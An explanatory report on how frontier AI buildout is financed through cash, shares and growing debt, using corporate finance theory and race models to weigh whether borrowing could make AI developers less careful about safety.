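# From internal cash to outside debt: how the financing of frontier AI changes its risks

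## How AI development is paid for, and what debt changes

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at any given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Training these models and running them for customers takes very large numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that can power and cool them. Someone has to pay for both before they earn anything. Through 2024, the large technology companies mostly paid from the cash their businesses brought in, according to Stefan Hepp in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. They and their partners now borrow for a growing share. According to the financial data company FactSet (2026), new debt at five of the largest companies rose from 9% of their spending on long-lived assets in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

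Borrowed money must be repaid, which may change who loses if AI disappoints, how long AI companies can wait for revenue, and how much care they take with the systems they build.

### Why frontier AI needs so much capital

Most of the cost of AI development is physical. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a training campus drawing 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs about $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for about $5.6 billion of that, or roughly two-thirds, the building for about $2.2 billion, and the power connections for about $0.4 billion. Older data centres are often a poor substitute. Air could cool a rack of ordinary servers, which drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of AI chips can draw 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, which is too much for air alone.

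Spending is also much higher than income. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving existing customers.

### One dollar, from the customer to the lender

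When a law firm pays to use Claude, Anthropic passes part of the money to a cloud company because it owns few of the machines it uses. Anthropic is an AI developer, a company that trains frontier models. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler, which runs cloud computing at the largest scale (chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), or a neocloud, a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. The cloud company must pay for chips and often rents a building from a data-centre developer, which finds the site, secures the power and manages construction. The data-centre developer owes interest to those who financed the building, which may be a bank, the buyers of its bonds, or a private-credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to borrowers outside the banks and the public bond markets.

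Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Lake Mariner, one of five sites intended for Anthropic. The project companies of TeraWulf, the data-centre developer, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to construct and own the buildings. Interest on the full sum is about $248 million a year. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the space as TeraWulf completes it, under an initial ten-year lease, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. Google has an interest in helping because it benefits when more of its chips are used and because it received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

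The chips are financed separately, through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created to own one project and borrow against it. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion to the SPV, which uses the money to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years.

So the company that borrows is often not the one that trains the model. Anthropic trains Claude, but TeraWulf's project companies and the chip-owning SPV owe the lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness, since neither had a public credit rating when he wrote. Even Meta, which trains its own models and borrows easily, used a separate venture to raise $27 billion for Hyperion, its Louisiana data centre. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls such arrangements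 "shadow borrowing". They work much like debt, but most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet.

### Where the cash shows up

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its ordinary activity, before capex. Free cash flow is the difference:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

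In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than the company spent on capex. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which uses the company's filing for its first public share sale, reports $3.93 billion of operating cash flow and $0.48 billion of capex, leaving $3.45 billion. By contrast, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, by Eufinger and Sakasai, puts Oracle's projected capex for 2026 at about twice its operating cash flow. About half of that spending would have to come from savings, new shares or borrowing.

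Anthropic's business needs substantial capital, but because Anthropic rents most of its computing, other companies record the capital expenditure. Anthropic's operating cash flow is already net of current rent but does not reflect future rent. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel and must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity.

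### Retained profit, new shares and debt

A company can fund its capex with profit it has kept, money from selling new shares, or debt. Shares are equity, the owners' stake in the company. Shareholders are promised no return and receive what is left after the company has paid all its debts.

| | Retained profit | New shares | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company owes | Nothing new: the money already belongs to the owners | A portion of whatever is left over, with no fixed amount | The sum borrowed, plus interest |
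| When | No date | No date | On dates in the contract |
| Who collects first in a failure | Existing creditors, then the owners | Existing creditors, then old and new owners together | Lenders, before any owner |
| Who can force a change of course | Directors, and the shareholders who elect them | The same people, plus any new shareholders with votes | Lenders too, if the borrower breaks the contract or needs another loan |

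Companies have reasons to borrow even though shares look undemanding in that table. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, point out that AI share prices swing widely, that companies can sell stock only during short periods, and that new shares leave existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company. Large share sales are still possible despite these obstacles, as when Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion sale in June 2026, according to FactSet.

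The last row of the table matters most for safety, but shareholders can have less power than it suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. A company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. An outside investor would therefore have trouble forcing Anthropic to move faster. A lender or landlord does not need a vote, because the company must pay what the contract requires, even if its charter commits it to benefiting humanity.

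Five terms describe how that power works. *Default* is a borrower's failure to make a payment or keep another essential term of the loan. *Maturity* is the date by which the borrower must repay the loan in full. *Refinancing* means taking out a new loan to repay an old one, which works only if someone is still willing to lend. *Collateral* is property the lender can seize and sell after a default. In some AI loans, the collateral consists of the chips. A *covenant* is a promise the borrower makes about its conduct, such as keeping its debt below a set fraction of the collateral's value. Breaking a covenant can give the lender rights even if the borrower has made every payment on time.

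Aldasoro and colleagues note that private-credit lenders often write covenants to fit a single deal. Lenders can also change a company's course by declining to lend again. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, argues that this could happen without any default. Many deals depend on the same few technology companies, so if those companies cut their spending plans, several investments could lose value at once, leaving lenders unwilling to fund new projects or refinance old ones.

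### Two meanings of risk, and the thesis

People who write about AI use the word "risk" for two different things. One is financial loss, such as when a share price falls or a pension fund gets back less than it lent. The other is harm from AI systems that a company built or released with too little care. Either can occur alone. A data centre can go bankrupt because nobody wants its chips, even if no model has caused harm, and a developer can release a dangerous model while paying all its bills on time.

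Harm caused by AI can become a financial loss for investors. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, treats misbehaving AI as an operational risk for investors that grows as models gain autonomy and could lead to legal liability or tighter regulation. Under the thesis examined here, the way companies raise money also affects how they treat safety. The thesis has three parts, and each could be true without the others.

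**Debt moves losses to other people.** Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth $6 billion. An owner who paid for it out of profits loses $4 billion. An owner who put in $1 billion and had a project company borrow the other $9 billion loses $1 billion, and the lenders lose $3 billion, unless somebody has guaranteed the gap. The owner's loss can be limited in this way because many project loans are non-recourse. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* that the lender may have first claim on the project's income but can generally recover little from the project's sponsor beyond the security in the contract. Hyperion has a similar share of debt to the example, about 90% of the project's value according to Van Nieuwerburgh, though Meta has guaranteed a minimum value for the project.

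Hepp expects the permanent losses in a bad scenario to fall first on private-credit funds and similar vehicles, and therefore on the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, along with some insurers. Few of the people whose savings are exposed will have chosen to invest in AI data centres. How much of the losses would reach them is much less certain. Nordqvist reports that Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su found substantial equity cushions on existing exposures, so owners would absorb a good deal of the losses before lenders lost anything.

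**Debt adds deadlines.** A company spending its own profits can wait for AI to pay off for as long as its directors and shareholders will tolerate. A company that borrows must pay interest and repay the loan on fixed dates. Long computing contracts have much the same effect, even where accountants do not record them as debt. In a filing quoted by Kahn, Anthropic wrote that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments, but its customers can often cut their usage at short notice. Tully notes, however, that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would help it get through a bad year.

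**Debt may weaken caution.** This is the least certain part, and the one with the most at stake for people who have no money in AI. Suppose a developer finds a worrying fault in a model and could spend six months fixing it. If it has no fixed payments to make, it loses six months of revenue from that model. If it has large payments due, the same delay might leave it unable to pay, and releasing the model early starts to look safer for the business. Theory also points to risk shifting, in which owners gamble because lenders bear part of the loss, and to debt overhang, in which owners refuse a worthwhile expense because most of its benefit would go to lenders. These arguments don't prove that debt weakens caution. Anthropic's sentence about its commitments concerns revenue, and reading a loosening of safety standards into it would be an inference.

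### The case for lenders as a brake

Debt can arguably restrain AI spending. A company spending its own profits answers mainly to its directors and shareholders, who may be as excited about AI as its managers are. A lender has good reason to be wary, because it loses money if AI fails but gains nothing extra if AI succeeds beyond expectations. For example, FactSet reports that S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July 2026 to one notch above speculative grade, citing its surging capital spending, negative free cash flow and reliance on a few customers. Eufinger and Sakasai add that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default has risen steeply.

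Lenders also seem able to slow the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives figures for worldwide AI debt issuance that fall from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. These two figures do not establish a trend, since a few very large deals can greatly change a monthly total. Still, the drop gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's August conclusion that financing was unlikely to be the near-term limit on computing growth. Epoch AI's evidence was that investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. That shows how willing lenders were in early 2026, but it cannot establish that they would stay willing.

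Van Nieuwerburgh warns that lenders who plan to sell their loans may check borrowers less carefully, because someone else will hold the loan when it goes bad. Even a diligent lender checks only whether it will be repaid, by studying the lease, the tenant's credit and the resale value of the chips. It has no comparable reason to ask how a developer tests its models, unless it expects a failure in testing to stop the payments. Slower construction might give safety researchers more time, but it might also push a developer that is short of money to release whatever it already has.

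The lenders at Lake Mariner have their contract with TeraWulf's project companies, which do not decide when Anthropic releases a model or how thoroughly it tests one. That debt can make Anthropic more or less careful only through the payments Anthropic owes Fluidstack and the terms on which it can next rent computing. Debt can affect model development more directly at Alphabet and Meta, because the company that sells the bonds also employs the people who train the models.

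## What corporate finance theory predicts

The economics of corporate debt starts from *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Modigliani and Miller, 1958), which proved that, under certain conditions, borrowing doesn't change the total value of a firm's shares and debts. That value depends on what investors expect the firm's assets to earn, however those earnings are divided between owners and lenders. The arguments that debt could make an AI company less careful all rely on the fact that some of these conditions fail in practice.

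### When financing makes no difference

Suppose two companies each expect to earn 10 a year from identical assets. One has no debt and is worth 100. The other owes 50 at 5% interest, and investors value its shares at 60, so the whole company is worth 110. An investor with a tenth of the indebted company's shares holds a stake worth 6 and receives a tenth of what remains after interest, or 0.75 a year. The investor could sell that stake, borrow 5 at 5%, and buy 11 worth of shares in the debt-free company. Those shares bring in 1.10 a year, which leaves 0.85 after interest. Anyone can make this trade, so investors keep selling the indebted company's shares and buying the other's until the two companies are worth the same. A similar trade, buying both the shares and the bonds of the indebted company, stops it from being worth less.

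Modigliani and Miller argued that borrowing does not make a company's financing cheaper overall, even though lenders accept a lower return than shareholders do, because debt makes the shares riskier and shareholders then require a higher return. In their illustration, a company worth 10,000 earns 1,000 a year and owes 4,000 at 5%. After 200 in interest, 800 a year is left for shareholders, whose shares are worth 6,000. Their expected return is 13.3%, compared with 10% without the debt, and the difference only compensates them for the added risk.

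The proof requires investors to be able to trade freely and to borrow on the same terms as companies. Taxes must not favour debt, and bankruptcy must transfer the assets to the lenders at no further cost. The company must also earn the same income from its assets however it financed them.

Several of these conditions fail for AI companies. Most countries let companies deduct interest from taxable profit, which encourages them to borrow but gives them no reason to test their models less. Bankruptcy is also costly. Modigliani and Miller acknowledged in a footnote that a run of temporary losses might force a sound company into liquidation, and that reorganising it could do lasting damage to its earnings. An AI developer with fixed computing bills and customers who can leave at short notice has more reason than most companies to worry about such losses.

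The condition that matters most for safety is that a company's income does not depend on how it is financed. If a company would run its business the same way with or without debt, debt cannot make it careless. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) developed the idea of agency costs, the losses that arise when people who share in an enterprise have different interests. They argued that these costs make income depend on financing, because the owners of an indebted company may choose different projects than they would without debt.

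*Capital Structure Puzzle* (Myers, 1984) describes a separate theory of why companies borrow, the "pecking order", in which companies prefer to use their own cash, then debt, and only then new shares. On this theory, a company's debt reflects how far its past spending has exceeded its cash, not necessarily an appetite for risk. This fits Aldasoro and colleagues' expectation that the scale of planned AI investment will push companies from operating cash flow to debt. It fits Alphabet's huge share sale in June 2026 less well, since Alphabet could still borrow easily.

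### What owners and lenders each receive

Let V be the value of a company's assets when its debt falls due, and D the amount it owes. Then:

owners receive max(V − D, 0)

lenders receive min(V, D)

If the value of the assets, V, is more than the debt, D, the lenders get D and the owners keep the rest. If V is less than D, the lenders take everything and the owners get nothing. The owners don't have to make up the shortfall, because the law limits their liability to what they put in. The two payoffs always add up to V.

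Jensen and Meckling compared the owners' position to holding a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. In effect, the owners can buy the company back from its lenders by paying D. They will do so if the company is worth more than D and walk away if it isn't. An option becomes more valuable when the range of possible outcomes widens, because its holder gains from the better outcomes and loses nothing more from the worse ones. Lenders are in the opposite position, so a wider range makes their claim less valuable.

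Aldasoro and colleagues find that share prices have run far ahead of debt-market pricing in the AI boom, and they treat the gap as a sign of tension. The gap may partly reflect the fact that only shareholders gain if AI earns far more than expected. Shareholders and lenders could therefore value AI companies very differently even if they agreed completely about the odds.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

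Suppose a developer owes 90 and must choose how to bring a new model to market. Under a cautious plan, with full testing, the company will be worth 120 for certain. Under a hasty plan, it is equally likely to be worth 200, if all goes well, or 20, if the model fails badly. For simplicity, there is no interest and everyone cares only about the average outcome.

| | Company | Owners | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
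| Caution | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Haste, if it succeeds | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Haste, if it fails | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Haste, on average | 110 | 55 | 55 |

Without debt, the owners would choose caution, because its average payoff is 120, compared with 110 for haste. With 90 of debt, they prefer haste, which raises their average payoff from 30 to 55 and lowers the lenders' from 90 to 55. The lenders lose 35 but the owners gain only 25, because haste reduces the total value by 10. Jensen and Meckling compared this behavior, known as risk shifting, to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own possible loss is limited to a very small stake.

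In this example, the owners prefer caution as long as the company owes less than 40, a third of its value under the cautious plan. Above 40, they prefer haste. So a company can borrow a fair amount with no effect on this choice, and then a little more debt can reverse it. The theory doesn't predict that every extra dollar of debt makes a company slightly more reckless.

The example also assumes that rushing an AI release widens the range of outcomes for the company. That seems reasonable if the release could either win a market or cause a scandal, but it would be wrong if being late were the greater danger to the company. If a developer expects to lose all its customers unless it releases quickly, haste might be safer for its lenders too, even if it were more dangerous for everyone else.

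### When only the lenders gain from safety work

Owners can also damage a company by refusing to spend money on it. Suppose again that the company owes 90 and will be worth either 130 or 60, with equal chance. Safety work costing 10 would raise the bad outcome from 60 to 85, perhaps by limiting the damage from a failure, and leave the good outcome unchanged. The work adds 25 half the time, or 12.5 on average, which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing.

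The owners would nevertheless lose the 10 they spent on it. With or without the work, they receive 40 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, where 85 is still less than the 90 owed. The gain would go to the lenders, whose average payoff would rise from 75 to 87.5. *The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) identified this problem, called debt overhang, as a cost of debt separate from risk shifting.

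Myers wrote mainly about new investment, but he applied the argument to any spending a company is free to cut, including maintenance, research and staff training. Safety testing seems to belong on that list, and his analysis gives a reason to expect it to be cut more than other spending. Owners have less reason to pay for an investment that makes the company less risky, because more of the benefit goes to the lenders, and more reason to pay for one that makes it riskier. A heavily indebted developer might therefore keep funding a speculative new product while cutting the tests that would protect the company from disaster.

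In principle, the two sides could solve this by renegotiating. If the lenders reduced their claim from 90 to 76 in exchange for the safety work, they would receive 76 for certain, slightly more than their previous average of 75. The owners would receive 21.5 on average after paying for the work, up from 20. Myers thought such bargains were possible but costly. Lenders need their own estimate of what the work is worth, because managers bargaining for a concession have reason to skew theirs. Outsiders find it hard to value even a factory repair. It is probably harder to estimate how much another month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious model failure, and the developer will know far more about that than any lender.

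Lenders might instead forbid the company to pay dividends, so that its cash has to stay in the company. That helps only partly. Suppose the company holds 10 in cash on top of the assets in the example. The owners receive 25 on average if it keeps the cash and 20 if it spends the cash on safety. They would still rather keep the cash, because it adds to their payoff in the good outcome.

Overhang arises when a debt falls due after the company has to decide whether to invest. If the debt falls due earlier, the owners must repay or renegotiate it first, and can then judge the investment on its merits. Short-term loans therefore reduce overhang, but the company has to return to its lenders more often, and they may refuse to renew.

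### Debt as discipline

Managers can also misuse a company's money. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers tend to make companies too large, because growth brings them power and higher pay. A company with plenty of cash doesn't have to raise money from outsiders, who would examine its plans. Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than accountants do, to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. He thought managers tended to waste this cash.

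Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s and gave the companies a lot of cash, but demand then fell, and by the early 1980s the industry had too much capacity. It still kept spending on exploration. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent on exploration and development produced oil and gas worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, such as a retailer (Mobil) and a maker of office equipment (Exxon).

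Debt can stop a company from spending cash on unprofitable projects, because it commits future cash to lenders. A company can cut its dividend when it likes, but lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it misses a debt payment. On this view, a cash-rich hyperscaler building data centres that will never pay for themselves would benefit from owing more money.

But Jensen's argument was about companies that borrow and then hand the money to shareholders, which leaves managers with less to spend. He says the benefit comes from debt "without retention of the proceeds". *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* credits him with transforming economists' understanding of payout policy, or how companies return money to shareholders. AI companies mostly borrow to build instead, and Jensen's evidence suggests that the difference matters. He reports that share prices rose by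 about 22% over two days when companies replaced shares with debt, but tended to fall when companies sold debt and kept the cash.

Jensen also expected debt to matter less for disciplining fast-growing companies with very profitable projects and no spare cash, because they have to keep returning to investors, who can judge their plans each time. This part of his argument fits AI best. A hyperscaler that used to fund data centres from its own profits must now persuade bond buyers. The monitoring comes from needing outside money, whether the company borrows it or issues new shares.

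The discipline of debt might make AI safer if it slowed reckless expansion. However, Jensen counted as waste any spending that earns less than the company's cost of capital. Safety research that mainly benefits the public could fail that test, just as Exxon's office-equipment business did. A company with spare cash can afford to do some unprofitable good, but a lender who makes the company more efficient may end that spending.

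### How lenders protect themselves

Lenders know that owners have these incentives, and can charge for them. Suppose the developer choosing between caution and haste needs to raise 90. If lenders trust it to be cautious, it can promise to repay 90. If they expect haste, that promise is worth only 55 to them. The developer must then promise 160, because lenders who receive 160 if haste succeeds and 20 if it fails get 90 on average. This leaves the owners with an expected 20, when they could have had 30 by committing to caution, so they bear the whole loss of 10 that haste causes. Jensen and Meckling concluded more generally that lenders who foresee risk shifting don't lose by it, because they pay less for the debt.

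But the higher price makes the incentive worse. Once the company has promised lenders 160, caution earns its owners nothing, because the lenders would take the full 120. The owners' only chance of a return is to rush. In 1958, Modigliani and Miller similarly argued that a higher interest rate never fully compensates lenders for extra risk, because it can push the borrower towards bankruptcy. They expected lenders to respond by setting stricter conditions and eventually refusing to lend.

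Those conditions are called covenants. In the example, the owners would be better off with a covenant that guaranteed caution at a cost of less than 10. Myers compared covenants to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, since the company agrees in advance to limits on what it will later want to do. A borrower can also reassure its lenders by paying an outside auditor to check its accounts. An AI developer could in principle do the same with an independent safety audit, if lenders believed that safety affected repayment and would charge less for the loan in return.

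The promise is hard to write into a contract. A covenant can limit dividends or new borrowing because anyone can check the figures. Jensen and Meckling thought that full protection would require covenants on most aspects of a company's operations, until the lenders were practically managing it. Myers wrote that no sane lawyer would try to write a contract requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions." A covenant to test models adequately would have the same problem, because the lender would have to define adequate testing. A narrower covenant could require, for example, that the company publish an evaluation before each release, but the company could comply with that and still test badly.

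Collateral lets a lender worry less about how the borrower behaves. If the chips would sell for enough to cover the loan, the lender can recover its money even if the borrower's business fails. This weakens the idea that lenders will supervise AI companies. The lender's protection depends on the chips keeping their value and on nobody else having a claim to them. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS warned in its annual report that companies often disclose little about the terms of circular financing deals, in which suppliers fund their own customers, and that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once.

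### Debt and competition

So far the developer has had no rivals. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, studied two competing companies that first choose how much to borrow and then choose how much to produce, before they know how strong the market will be. Each company acts for its shareholders, whose expected payoff is:

∫ [R(q, q′, z) − D] f(z) dz, taken over z from ẑ upwards

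R is the company's operating profit, q is its output and q′ is its rival's output. z is the strength of the market, f(z) gives the likelihood of each value of z, and ẑ is the value at which the company can just repay its debt D. The formula excludes values of z below ẑ because shareholders get nothing at those values, however badly the company does. More debt raises ẑ, so shareholders ignore more of the bad outcomes.

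Suppose that expanding a service would add 6 to profit in a strong market and subtract 8 in a weak one, and that the two markets are equally likely. A company without debt would not expand, since it would lose 1 on average. But if a company has so much debt that a weak market would bankrupt it anyway, its shareholders would gain 6 in a strong market and lose nothing more in a weak one, so they would expand. Brander and Lewis compared this to a football team that starts taking chances when it is losing late in a game, because losing by more is no worse.

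In Brander and Lewis's model, a company that takes on debt commits itself to producing more, and its rival responds by producing less. Each company therefore has a reason to borrow even if it doesn't need the money. When both borrow, both produce more than they would like, which worsens the prisoner's dilemma that competitors already face. Brander and Lewis also found that a company run for its lenders would produce less than one run for its shareholders. This gives some support to the idea that lenders would restrain a company, but only if they control it.

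Brander and Lewis's result that debt makes companies produce more may not mean that debt makes AI developers release models sooner. They thought their approach would work for other forms of competition, including research spending, but the result depends on extra output being most profitable when the market is strong. If it is most profitable when the market is weak, debt makes companies hold back. Early release could plausibly fit either case. A developer might gain most from it when businesses are eager to buy AI, or when customers are scarce and the first developer to win them keeps them. The model also assumes that each company can see how much the other owes, which is doubtful when much of the borrowing is in private deals with undisclosed terms.

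*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) argues that the way investors discipline managers can make a company vulnerable to its competitors. Investors who can't easily tell whether managers are doing a good job may threaten to stop funding the company if its results are poor. The threat encourages managers to work harder, but it also gives rivals a reason to make the company's results worse. A rival with plenty of cash can cut its prices and accept losses until the weaker company's funding ends. The best contract balances these effects by making investors somewhat slower to withdraw funding than they would be if they only had to motivate managers.

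An independent AI developer competing with Google could be vulnerable to this kind of attack, since Google can subsidise its models from its other businesses. Delaying a release for safety reasons would then be risky for the developer, because one bad year could end its funding. Relations between AI companies are more complicated than in the theory, though. A company that earns money from a rival's growth, as Google does from Anthropic's, has less reason to destroy it.

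Later models do not settle whether debt makes companies more or less aggressive. Povel and Raith (2004) list three that predict more aggressive competition, two that predict less, and one in which either can happen. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* revisits Brander and Lewis's result under the assumption that lenders know less than borrowers and design the loan accordingly. Expanding then raises the company's financing costs, and on balance debt makes it compete less aggressively. In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul applies this kind of reasoning to AI and finds that racing to commit early through debt makes a bust more likely. Together, these models don't justify a confident prediction that borrowing will speed up AI releases.

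### Which companies the theory fits

Risk shifting and debt overhang both require a real chance that the company will be unable to repay its debt, and for most hyperscalers that chance is small. Suppose the developer in the first example also owned an advertising business worth 1,000. Its owners would receive 1,030 from caution and 1,020 on average from haste, so they would choose caution despite the 90 of debt. Alphabet's and Microsoft's shareholders would bear nearly all the losses from a failed AI model. Jensen's theory fits these companies better, because they have had enough cash to overbuild without raising money from outside investors.

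A hyperscaler can regain the option by borrowing through a separate project company on non-recourse terms, provided it gives no guarantee like Meta's for Hyperion. That could encourage it to build too many data centres, but it gives the hyperscaler little reason to test its models less, because the parent company and its shareholders would bear the damage from a bad model. The theory predicts at least some distortion at Oracle, whose finances are weaker, but Oracle mainly builds capacity for other companies' models.

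Neoclouds fit the theory of risky debt much more closely. They borrow heavily against chips and may depend on a few customers, so a fall in demand could wipe out their owners' stake. Their owners would then have reason to bet on further expansion and to cut spending that mostly protects lenders. Myers's argument about discretionary spending applies to how well a neocloud maintains and guards its machines, but not to how developers test their models, which the neocloud doesn't control. If those machines hold valuable models, weak security could become a safety problem.

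The hardest case is an independent developer that doesn't yet make a profit. Myers predicted that companies whose value lies mostly in future opportunities would borrow less than companies with solid assets, because those opportunities can vanish if the company stops investing. This roughly matches AI finance, where much of the debt is attached to buildings and chips that other companies own. But a developer that has promised to pay for computing for years has something like a large debt, even if it has few loans. The theory predicts little distortion while investors value the developer far above its commitments, and much more if that value collapses. That collapse could happen quickly, because the developer's value rests on expectations about AI that a single bad year might change.

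The distortion may also be smaller than the examples imply, because they assume that managers do whatever benefits shareholders most. Managers can lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy, so they may be more cautious than shareholders would like. The trustees who generally elect most of Anthropic's board have no option payoff to protect, though a shortage of cash would limit what even a conscientious board could do.

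### People outside the contract

Owners and lenders have good reason to solve these problems, because between them they bear the losses. But even a contract that always led the company to choose whatever maximises V would not protect people harmed by the company's models, because harm to outsiders doesn't reduce V unless someone makes the company pay for it. If haste were worth 130 on average and caution 120, owners and lenders could agree on haste even if haste did 300 of damage to everyone else.

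The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. This would be true even of a company with no debt, and it is probably a larger problem than anything debt adds.

Debt can weaken a company's incentive to prevent accidents, even where the law holds it liable for them. Suppose a company has assets worth 120 and causes an accident for which a court orders it to pay 100. With no debt, it pays the victims in full and its owners lose 100. Now suppose it owes 90 to lenders with collateral, who are usually entitled to payment before accident victims. The lenders collect their 90, the victims get the remaining 30, and the owners lose only the 30 that their stake was worth. Because the accident costs the owners less than a third as much, the threat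 of a lawsuit gives them much less reason to prevent it.

The lenders in this example lose nothing, so they have no financial reason to ask about safety before they lend. If they had no collateral and ranked equally with the victims, they would recover about 57 and the victims about 63, so the lenders would want to know how likely an accident was. Whether lenders discourage dangerous AI may therefore depend on who has first claim to the company's assets.

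Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it doesn't have enough assets to compensate its victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* notes that large companies can be judgment-proof too, and cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability. The damages from a serious enough AI disaster could exceed any developer's assets, with or without debt. Such a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, so the paper argues that governments would have to require insurance.

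Making developers liable also has an uncertain effect on safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment (2026)* models a company that provides an AI model and others that build products on it. In one case, making the provider liable for accidents changes neither safety investment nor profits, because the provider charges its business customers higher fees to cover the liability.

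## Formal models of an AI race run on borrowed money

Competition can lead companies to spend too much on AI even if none of them borrows. Economists study this with contest models, in which companies spend money to win shares of a prize, such as the future market for AI services. Each company considers the cost of its spending but ignores the losses it imposes on rivals. Debt can enlarge the contest and make failure more damaging.

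### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose that n companies compete for a market worth V. Company i spends xᵢ, and all the companies together spend X. In the standard contest formula, a company's share of the market equals its share of the spending:

share of company i = xᵢ / X

profit of company i = V × xᵢ / X − xᵢ

A company keeps spending until one more dollar brings in only one more dollar of revenue. It reaches that point when:

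V × (X − xᵢ) / X² = 1

With two identical companies, X is 2x and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4. If the market is worth 100, each company spends 25, wins half the market and makes a profit of 25.

Both would do better if they each spent 1, since they would still split the market and keep 49 each. But neither can trust the other to hold back, because if one then raised its spending to 10, it would win 91% of the market and keep about 81.

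With n identical companies, X is nx, and the same condition gives:

spending per company = V × (n − 1) / n²

total spending = V × (n − 1) / n

Five companies would each spend 16, or 80 in total, and keep only 4. As more companies join, total spending approaches the value of the whole market. The last dollar each company spends is worth it to that company but adds nothing overall, because all the revenue it brings in comes from rivals.

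### When spending enlarges the market

Spending on AI produces some value, because more computing lets companies build better models and serve more customers. Suppose total revenue is 20√X, where X is total spending, so revenue grows more and more slowly as spending rises. Suppose also that this revenue captures everything AI is worth to society. The efficient level of spending is then 100, where the last dollar spent adds one dollar of revenue.

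A single company would choose that level. Competing companies would spend more:

| Companies | Total spending | Total revenue | Profit for all companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 5 | 324 | 360 | 36 |
| 10 | 361 | 380 | 19 |

When two companies together spend 225, the last dollar adds only 67 cents to total revenue. The company that spends it still earns a full dollar, because it takes the other 33 cents from its rival. Spending that dollar is sensible for the company, but total spending is 2.25 times the efficient level.

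That ratio depends on how quickly revenue grows with capacity. In the table, doubling total spending raises revenue by 41%. If it raised revenue by only 23%, two companies would spend about three times the efficient level, because more of each company's gain from extra capacity would come from taking the other's customers rather than from enlarging the market.

### The BIS model of the AI race

In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul models AI companies competing over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. The companies can pay for their investment with debt and circular financing. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals.

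In the model, AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level under cautious assumptions, and about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that a lower price brings in fewer extra sales. In that case, extra data centres mostly push down the price of AI services, and a company that builds them gains mainly at its rivals' expense.

This over-investment leaves the industry exposed if revenue falls short of expectations, and larger booms end in deeper busts. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the boom can last only if AI strongly improves productivity.

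The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the model to compare two outcomes for total AI capex of up to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. For each, it calculates the industry's surplus, which is revenue minus capex and debt payments. In the first outcome, AI brings in its full expected revenue. In the second, AI's productivity is 50% lower, some partnerships between companies break up, and indebted companies have to sell assets cheaply. The surplus shrinks as competition drives capex higher, and it can turn negative in the second outcome.

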